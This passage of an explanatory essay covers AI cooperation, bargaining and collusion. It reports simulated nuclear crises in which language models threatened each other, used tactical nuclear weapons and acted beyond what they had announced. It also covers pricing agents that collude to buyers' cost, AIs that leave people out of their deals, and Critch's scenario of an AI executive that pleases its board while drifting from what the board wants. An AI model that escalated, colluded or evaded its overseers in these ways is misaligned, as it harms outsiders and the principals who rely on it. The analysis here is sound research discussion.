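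Customers can also lose out without any agreement between competitors. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. One such bias is the strong preference for the first offer seen in Microsoft's simulated marketplace. A platform that earns commission could learn from its own sales figures alone to show expensive sellers first, and those sellers could learn from theirs to charge more when they appear at the top.

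### How models make and answer threats

Evidence about threats is scarcer and harder to interpret. In early trials by Oesterheld and colleagues, some models seemed never to give in to threats, so the researchers rewrote the prompt to get more varied answers. Refusing every threat protects an agent if others know about the policy and stop threatening it, but otherwise its principal suffers the damage each time a threat is carried out. The researchers doubted whether the policy was reasonable.

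In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear-armed power. Every turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do, then privately chose an action from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95% of the games, and each model went on to use tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from minor ones to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest option they used, returning to the starting position, made up 6.9% of their choices.

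The models were good at several of the skills that cooperation needs, but they used them against each other. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, which built trust. Once a crisis became nuclear, 60% to 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign just before the deadline. One of the simulation's random accidents turned that campaign into all-out war. Payne also found that conflicts escalated faster when each side found the other credible. Credibility alone may therefore not keep the peace, since a rival that always carries out its threats is also credible.

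The scenarios encouraged some of this behaviour. In some scenarios, the leaders were told that backing down could cost them their allies, and every game ended with a winner and a loser, so the models may simply have been trying to win a war game. The results show that a model can predict its opponent fairly well and still not look for terms both sides could accept, but they don't show how an AI would advise a real government.

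### Deals that leave people out

Two AIs might reach agreements with each other more quickly and reliably than with people. They could exchange thousands of proposals while a person was reading the first. If they could inspect each other's code or test copies of each other, they would also have better grounds for trusting each other than for trusting a human. They might then leave people out of their deals even if they had no hostility toward people.

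For example, suppose two AIs and a person could produce 150 together, the AIs could produce only 90 without the person, and either total would be split equally. If everyone can be trusted, each AI gets 50 by including the person and 45 by leaving the person out. But if the person can't make a binding promise, and the three-way deal collapses 20% of the time and leaves everyone with nothing, each AI averages only 40 from it. The AIs will therefore deal only with each other, even though the three-way deal would produce 120 on average and theirs produces 90.

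The person could try to get back in by accepting a smaller share. To make the risk worthwhile, each AI would need 56.25 when the deal holds, which leaves at most 37.50 for the person. If three-way deals failed 40% of the time, nothing would be left for the person. People who can't make themselves as trustworthy as an AI may therefore have to accept worse terms or be left out. Contracts and deposits would help if they bound people as firmly as code binds an AI.

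Robin Hanson has suggested another protection: helping today's laws survive into the age of AI. If AIs need laws to keep the peace among themselves, the same laws might also protect people. Wei Dai replied that AIs able to coordinate by other means, such as merging, would not need laws, let alone today's laws.

Others in that debate drew on history to argue that a group that coordinates badly can't rely on the arrangements of groups that coordinate well. A tiger that seizes a child may be bewildered when the whole band attacks it, since the child is already dead and the attackers are risking their lives. Raiders who sack one farming village might be just as surprised when many other villages join forces to send trained soldiers after them. When European colonial powers divided territory among themselves, they often left their local allies out of the settlement. A Native American leader would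 have been badly wrong to expect the rules Europeans used among themselves to protect other nations too.

These analogies are chosen with hindsight, and they differ from AI in that colonial powers served their own interests from the start, whereas AI agents start out working for people. As long as agents faithfully serve the people they work for, those most at risk of exclusion are people with no agent or a weak one, since stronger agents tend to take a larger share. The comparison with colonial powers fits better if AIs come to pursue their own goals. Some schemes for keeping such AIs safe rely on AI systems to check one another without colluding.

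### Whether wider skill is good on balance

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge all three dangers but propose, as a starting point, that large and widely shared gains in cooperative competence usually leave people better off overall. They give two theoretical arguments and one historical argument for this, but consider the question open.

Their first argument is that the people who cooperate gain by definition, while harm to outsiders is only an indirect effect. If everyone becomes better at cooperating, the direct gains should usually outweigh the indirect losses. But the indirect losses can be larger, as in Lee's market, where buyers lose more from a full cartel than the sellers gain. Buyers could use their new skill to bargain as a group, but four sellers can organise far more easily than thousands of customers. The first argument is therefore strongest where everyone affected can take part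 in the deal.

The second argument is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, while gains in cooperative skill add up. Suppose two firms can each extract 20 from the other by threats. If both improve and can extract 30, neither ends up ahead. But if only one improves, it gains 10 at the other's expense each time they deal. Coercive skills therefore cancel out only if both sides acquire them at about the same time, and a firm or state that gets a new model first may have a long time to use its lead.

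Even a perfect balance of power can be expensive. In Powell's model, evenly matched states had to keep arming to deter each other. Dafoe and colleagues say that this second argument works best for coercion that only redistributes wealth. For destructive abilities they rely on deterrence, and point out that leaders with nuclear weapons have been far more careful with one another. That record is encouraging but covers only a few human governments over eighty years. In Payne's simulations, mutual nuclear threats usually failed to prevent nuclear use.

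The historical argument is that large cooperative structures have generally done better than small parasitic ones. Cells joined to form multicellular organisms, and tribes gave way to cities, states and global trade. But a structure can succeed without being good for everyone inside it. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the health and welfare of the median person probably declined for a long time after the agricultural revolution, which also brought inequality and warfare. The 2020 paper says that competition between groups plausibly drove all of these transitions. This history therefore also includes the people who lost, such as the colonised peoples in the earlier analogy.

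Wider skill at cooperating might also help AIs to restrain a dangerous one. Suppose any three of five AIs could stop a sixth from seizing power. Each AI that joins in loses 5, and each of the five loses 20 if nobody stops the sixth. An AI that acts alone loses its 5 without stopping the sixth, so each may hold back, like the stag hunters who doubted each other. AIs that could make conditional promises would do better, because each could agree to act if two others did.

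This kind of restraint is coercion used for a good purpose. Dafoe and colleagues point out that much human cooperation depends on punishment: a contract works partly because each side accepts a penalty for breaking it, and states rely on a monopoly on force to keep order. An AI with no coercive skill would be little use against a dangerous one. But an alliance strong enough to stop a rogue AI might also be strong enough to overrule people. Such an alliance is reassuring only if its members remain loyal to their principals, or if people keep enough power to break it up.

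### Which skills should come first

Dafoe wants cooperative skill to come before the power to do serious damage. He attributes the opposite preference to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have warned for years that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky has described a possible design of this kind, a "behaviorist genie", which would understand materials and machines well but have only crude models of minds. This would make it less able to manipulate its users, and presumably also a poor negotiator.

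The disagreement depends largely on whose goals the AIs will pursue. If they faithfully serve different principals, the main danger is that they fail to reach agreement, and early cooperative skill helps. If they have harmful goals of their own, understanding people helps them manipulate, and understanding other AIs helps them collude. Anyone unsure which to expect has a reason to look for skills that help AIs reach agreement without making manipulation or collusion much easier.

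It may also be too late to postpone social skill in language models. They learn from human writing, which is full of bargaining, persuasion and deceit, and the models in Payne's crises already reasoned at length about what their rivals believed. A developer that wanted the Yudkowsky order would probably have to train a different kind of system, and might lose customers to rivals that didn't. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that a new technology opens a door and that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". This competition makes either order hard to impose, especially one that requires firms to withhold something useful.

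A more modest aim is to favour skills and tools that help cooperation more than coercion. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that ordinary talk may do this, because listeners can ignore messages that do them more harm than good. But listeners have to recognise the harm first, and the agents fooled by a fake system message in the MIT tournament did not. Trusted mediators and hardware that verifies what a sensor recorded look more promising, since they help honest parties more than liars.

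Another suggestion is to favour multilateral commitments, such as contracts, over unilateral ones, because one party can commit to a threat without the other's consent. If the manufacturer could bind itself only through agreements that the retailer also signed, it couldn't commit to delivering late, and the retailer might ignore the threat. The protection is incomplete, because somebody with another way to cause harm can force a victim to sign.

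The distinction between the two kinds of commitment is also not always clear. Some American states have promised to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states make the same promise. Each promise is unilateral, but together they work like a contract. Banning unilateral commitments could therefore prevent useful conditional promises as well as threats.

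Contracts don't prevent collusion, since every member of a cartel consents to it. A tool can thus favour cooperation over coercion and still make collusion easier. In Lee's market, a seller that undercuts the others can gain at most about 0.15 a round, so a contract that fined it 0.20 would make undercutting unprofitable and sustain the cartel. The contracts in *CoopEval* raised cooperation in much the same way. Human courts refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, and a system that automatically enforced contracts between AI agents would need a way to refuse them too.

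### If the skill arrives by default

The reasons to expect cooperative skill by default are also reasons to expect these harms. Avoiding a price war is useful to almost any seller, whatever it wants the profit for. The general reasoning ability that helps an agent find a good deal can also help it find a rival's weak point, or a high price that every seller will keep. A shop whose profit rose from 0.08 to 0.20 after it installed a new pricing agent would probably keep the agent, perhaps without knowing about the collusion.

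The harms may in one respect arrive more reliably than the benefits, because pressure from clients will do more to correct bargaining failures than to correct collusion. Clients have a reason to replace an agent that ruins their deals. But when sellers' agents collude, most of the loss falls on buyers, who didn't choose those agents and can't replace them.

People who expect AI systems to become better negotiators on their own have less reason to work on that skill, but just as much reason to work on the rules that govern how these systems negotiate. For example, competition authorities would need to test pricing agents under the conditions in which firms use them. Bichler and colleagues conclude that inspecting the model and its prompt isn't enough, because the same model can compete or keep prices high depending on the information it receives and how often it sets a price.

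## Whether the problem can be left to later, more capable AI

People will need years to work out how AI agents should bargain and to write rules for them. Much more capable AI systems might do the same work in weeks, which is a reason to leave it to them.

### The case for waiting

The post *why are we so complacent about ai hell* complained that few people work on preventing AI conflicts that could cause extreme suffering. One reader replied that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, "won't need humans to tell it the best bargaining math it can use". Such an AI would lose a great deal by bargaining badly, so it would have a strong reason to learn to bargain well, and people are unlikely to do better.

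A more modest version of the argument assumes only that AI assistants will do what their principals want. Suppose a team could solve a bargaining problem in four years if it started now. If it waited five years for assistants that made research ten times as fast, it would need less than five months. The answer would come in year 5.4 instead of year 4, but would take a tenth of the labour. Starting now is worth the extra labour only if somebody needs the answer before year 5.4.

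In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni accept that aligned AI assistants could do much of the technical research on reducing AGI conflict, and conclude that people should put off the questions that can wait. The dispute is therefore about which questions can't wait.

### Weapons before verification

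AIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or build successors that both sides trust, as Clifton warned. One reason to expect that order is that an AI can attack alone, whereas verification requires at least two parties to agree on a method. AI could also gain destructive power without further advances, because governments already own missiles and could hand control of them to a system no better than a human diplomat at reaching agreements.

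Such a conflict might also move too fast for people to stop. Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours the example of the 2010 flash crash, when trading algorithms triggered a sell-off that briefly wiped out trillions of dollars in market value. Emergency rules halted trading and allowed the market to unwind the trades. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, worries about a similar "flash escalation" in war, where nobody could undo a missile strike.

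Governments could avoid this danger by keeping people in charge of weapons until AI systems were good at preventing wars. Sceptics of early work on the problem doubt that leaders would hand irreversible decisions to a system that bargains badly.

But leaders might misjudge the system. If it does better than their staff at logistics and intelligence analysis, they may assume it is just as good at handling a crisis, even though nobody has properly tested it on that. Fear of a faster rival would give them a reason to skip the tests. And if leaders do judge the system correctly, it may be because researchers have already developed good tests of cooperative skill, which is part of the early work in dispute.

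### When becoming transparent costs a lead

AIs that can't read each other could redesign themselves to be more transparent, but as Clifton pointed out, one that stops to do so may fall behind. Suppose two AIs get the following payoffs, with A's first:

| | B redesigns | B stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **A redesigns** | 50, 50 | 30, 55 |
| **A stays opaque** | 55, 30 | 40, 40 |

Each does better by staying opaque, whatever the other does, so both end up with 40. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, and a more intelligent AI would make the same choice. But if the lead were less valuable, so that an AI got only 45 by staying opaque while the other redesigned, each would redesign as long as it expected the other to. The objection is therefore strongest when a few months' lead is worth a lot.

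Developers could avoid the problem by making their systems easy to inspect from the start. Developers also compete with each other, but firms in the same country can at least sign contracts.

### Decisions that last

A later AI can correct earlier mistakes only if it is free to do so. If an early AI makes a commitment that binds its wiser successors, they may have to fight a war they can see is pointless, like the two AGIs in Kokotajlo's example.

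Stefan Torges of the Center on Long-Term Risk points out in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021) that developers may also lock in an AI's bargaining habits by accident. Torges notes that an AI's initial beliefs about other agents could depend on the random numbers used to set up its neural network, or on which agents it met in training.

Such differences can lead to a fight. Suppose an AI demands 30 from a rival and threatens a fight in which the rival would lose 50. The rival should give in if it thinks the threat is more than 60% likely to be real. One reasonable rival might put the chance at 70% and give in, while another might put it at 50% and refuse. If the threat is real and the AI making it wrongly expects its rival to give in, they fight. More evidence might bring the AIs' estimates together, but they may have little evidence about how either would behave in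 a crisis that has never happened.

People raised in different places also bargain differently. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of some money, and neither gets anything if the offer is refused. Torges cites research by Henrich and colleagues in which the average offer was usually 42% to 48% among Western university students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Most studies also find less cooperation between people from different cultures than within one culture. Torges considers this weak evidence for incompatible bargaining habits, since ordinary distrust of strangers could also explain it. AIs that learn from much the same human writing may differ less than these societies do.

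Clifton doesn't think people have to solve every bargaining problem in advance. One aim is to start early aligned AIs in a "basin of attraction of good bargaining", from which they could work out the rest without first making disastrous commitments. Clifton suggests a manual for human overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage. Writing one would be much less work than finding the best way to bargain, but people would need to do it before the first of these AIs start negotiating.

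All of this assumes the AIs are aligned. If they aren't, they may never help with the research, and waiting for them would be a mistake. Early work could still help a little, for instance by removing contests in training that reward spite, though it is hard to steer a misaligned AI's behaviour.

### Misreading the principal

An AI can try to serve its principal and still start a conflict that the principal wouldn't have approved. Suppose a government's AI can accept a settlement worth 60, or hold out for 100 with a 30% risk of war. The government has told it to count a war as a loss of 20. Holding out averages 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, so the AI holds out. But the government forgot to include civilian deaths, which would have raised the loss to 100. Holding out would then average only 40, so the government would have wanted the settlement.

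The AI may also misunderstand how its principal wants to approach a negotiation, for example whether to commit to a demand before hearing the other side. An aligned AI should ask before taking any irreversible step. Asking should prevent most such mistakes in treaty talks that last for months. It works less well when a crisis moves too fast for questions, or when the principal has told the AI not to ask because asking is slow. Some principals also won't have a settled view. An AI that helps them form one will influence what they decide, so it matters how its developers have taught it to help.

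### Agreeing on how to agree

Torges also argues that superintelligence wouldn't guarantee agreement even if nobody had locked anything in. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, both governments would have regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, yet they came close to starting one. Torges thinks even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev might have failed to agree, because there can be "incompatibility problems all the way down".

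In the river dispute described earlier, one standard of fairness gave country A 50 units of water and another gave it 67. The countries' AIs could discuss which standard to use, but each country would get 17 more units under the standard that favors it, so they would still have a dispute. The AIs could look for a fair procedure for choosing the standard, but then they might disagree about the procedure.

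Better bargaining mathematics can't determine which standard of fairness an AI should use, because the right choice depends on what everybody else does, as it does when choosing which side of the road to drive on. But this shows only that failure is possible. People can argue endlessly about what is fair and still settle most of their disputes. Torges accepts that many advanced AIs might reason their way to a standard they can all accept, but doubts that training is certain to make them that reasonable.

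Today's developers may find it easier to agree because they know less about who will benefit. Suppose two developers have to choose a standard before they know which country each of their AIs will represent. If each AI is equally likely to represent either country, both standards give each developer an average of 50, so neither developer has a reason to prefer one standard, but both still have a strong reason to want their AIs to use the same one. Torges adds that people's dislike of losses may help by making them keener to avoid a catastrophe than to win a larger share.

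This advantage disappears as the developers learn more. A developer that is 80% sure its AI will represent country A expects 0.8 × 67 + 0.2 × 33 ≈ 60 from the standard that favours A, and 50 from the other standard. A company or state that expects to stay ahead already has a reason to hold out for rules that favour the stronger side.

### Whether developers would agree by themselves

Torges models the developers' choice as a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people prefer different concerts but would both rather go together than alone. Each developer gives its AI one of two bargaining rules. If both choose the same rule, the developer who prefers it gets a payoff of 3 and the other gets 2. If they choose different rules, neither gets anything.

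If one developer chooses first and the other sees the choice, the other will match it, since a payoff of 2 is better than nothing. If they choose at the same time, they may fail to match. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each picks its own favourite 60% of the time, the rules clash 52% of the time, and each developer averages a payoff of only 1.2.

Repeated releases don't necessarily help. A developer that refuses to match its rival gives up 2 on that release. If this makes the rival switch, the developer gains 1 on each later release, so holding out is worthwhile if there are at least three more. But the rival can reason the same way, so both may hold out. Once the rules match, neither developer gains by changing its own, so the agreement needs no enforcement.

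A close race resembles the version in which both sides choose at the same time. Torges thinks agreement is close to certain only when one developer is clearly ahead, and that developer might then be so far ahead that it hardly needs to bargain.

Developers may also reach compatible rules without planning to. If their agents kept failing to make deals, developers could adjust the agents until they succeeded, or install the same negotiating module from another company. This could work well for small contracts, where failures are frequent and do little harm, but it is less useful for a crisis that may happen only once. Torges suggests letting AIs from different laboratories practise together, or testing each new system against existing ones in a sealed environment. Later developers might then adapt their systems to the first one, but this would also give everyone a reason to release first.

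Conventions could spread in a similar way. With the payoffs above, an AI would do better to abandon its favourite rule once more than 60% of the AIs it dealt with used the other one. *why are we so complacent about ai hell* expresses the hope of putting good solutions into public training data early, so that future AIs can coordinate on them. On this view, rational AIs would willingly adopt a way of avoiding conflict, but people might still influence which one they adopt.

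The developers could also build a single AI together. This would avoid negotiation between separate systems, but the developers would have to agree on the AI's goals and combine their teams. Torges thinks that a joint system would be safer, but that separate, compatible systems would probably be easier to arrange. Rival national projects might be especially reluctant to merge.

### Critch and Christiano on existing institutions

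In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) argued that society could be in danger even if each AI served its principal well. The economy might become too fast and complicated for people to follow, and Critch doubted that existing legal norms were developed enough to keep it stable.

In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano described two obvious ways for society to cope. People could keep forming firms and governments as they do now, and these would use AI. AIs representing individuals could also deal with one another in markets and democracies. Christiano agreed that legal systems might fall behind, but he thought the main remedy was to improve them directly and doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

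Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency doesn't automatically make society healthier, and might speed up its destruction. Critch thought an AI also has to fit into society, which means being transparent and visibly fair. Otherwise people will fight over what it is doing and whom it benefits. Critch accepted that a very well aligned AI might notice this and redesign itself, but thought it safer to build AI that way from the start.

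A follow-up post by Critch, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes how this could end in disaster. Companies let AI take over their management, and companies that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade with each other faster than banks and regulators can follow. In one version, some countries relax their rules to attract these companies, and stricter countries have to do the same or lose influence. Eventually, the companies use up things people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. It makes little difference which company or country moves first, because competition pushes the others in the same direction.

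In the discussion that followed, Critch explained why the companies' boards don't prevent this. Each board lets its AI chief executive consult it less often because consultation slows the company down. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano objected that an AI that keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants is misaligned, and that preventing this is a central aim of alignment research. The disagreement is partly about whether to call the problem misalignment or failed bargaining, but it also affects what researchers should do. Christiano would improve the AIs' alignment, while Critch would work on helping the companies agree.

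The pressure to abandon human needs may also be weaker than in the story. Suppose one company reinvests 95% of its income and spends the rest on people, while the others reinvest 99%. If each company's growth rate is proportional to the share it reinvests, then by the time the others have grown 10,000-fold, the first company's size relative to theirs has fallen by only about a third. That should leave plenty of time to respond. Critch was more worried about the early stages of the race, when even a small advantage might frighten rivals into copying it.

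Christiano also favoured making AI relatively better at tasks that help guide society, which he called one of the most important kinds of research apart from alignment. So even someone who expects AIs to work through ordinary institutions can have reason to want some abilities to arrive before others.

### Having the skill sooner

Dafoe's case for early work also depends on timing. Even if AI systems would gain some cooperative skill anyway, work now could make them better at cooperating by the time they become powerful.

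Suppose AI systems gain the power to start a devastating conflict three years before they can reliably avoid one, and that each year in between carries a 5% risk of such a conflict. The total risk is then about 14%. If early work brings the ability to avoid conflict forward by a year, the risk falls to just under 10%. If the same work also brings the destructive power forward by a year, the risk stays at 14%. If the ability to avoid conflict was going to arrive first anyway, there is no dangerous period for early work to shorten.

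Faster AI research could also shorten the gap. If AI assistants made all progress five times as fast, a three-year gap would shrink to about seven months, and the risk would fall to 3% if the risk per year stayed the same. But faster progress could also make each month more dangerous, for instance by giving rivals less time to adjust.

Early work matters only if it closes such a gap or prevents a mistake that later systems couldn't undo. Its results also have to reach the developers who build the powerful systems, and survive further training. The benefit has to outweigh any help the work gives to coercion or collusion.

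The work also has to be something that wouldn't happen in time anyway. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe recommended looking for safety work that "would not otherwise be done by the market in time". Dafoe compared it to a seatbelt that AGI will need but that companies have no reason to develop for earlier systems. One example was AI hiding its true goals, which may become a serious problem only around the time AI becomes very powerful. The same reasoning applies to bargaining. Companies will learn from lost sales that their agents haggle badly, but they won't learn from sales how an agent behaves when two states make incompatible threats.

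Tests of cooperative skill may be another example. Dafoe, who helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation, said the foundation had found them a particularly effective way to encourage progress, and called them a kind of public good. Any developer can use a test that somebody else has paid for, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others. Developers have also mostly tested their AI systems in isolation, which reveals little about how those systems will interact.

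People also need to coordinate with each other before they build the most powerful systems. Dafoe imagines that alignment is 90% solved, so that AI systems behave as intended within known limits and become unreliable beyond them. If the world's governments could coordinate, they could keep AI within those limits. Otherwise, competition might push them past the limits. Governments would need to agree to stay within the limits before they had a superintelligence to help them negotiate.
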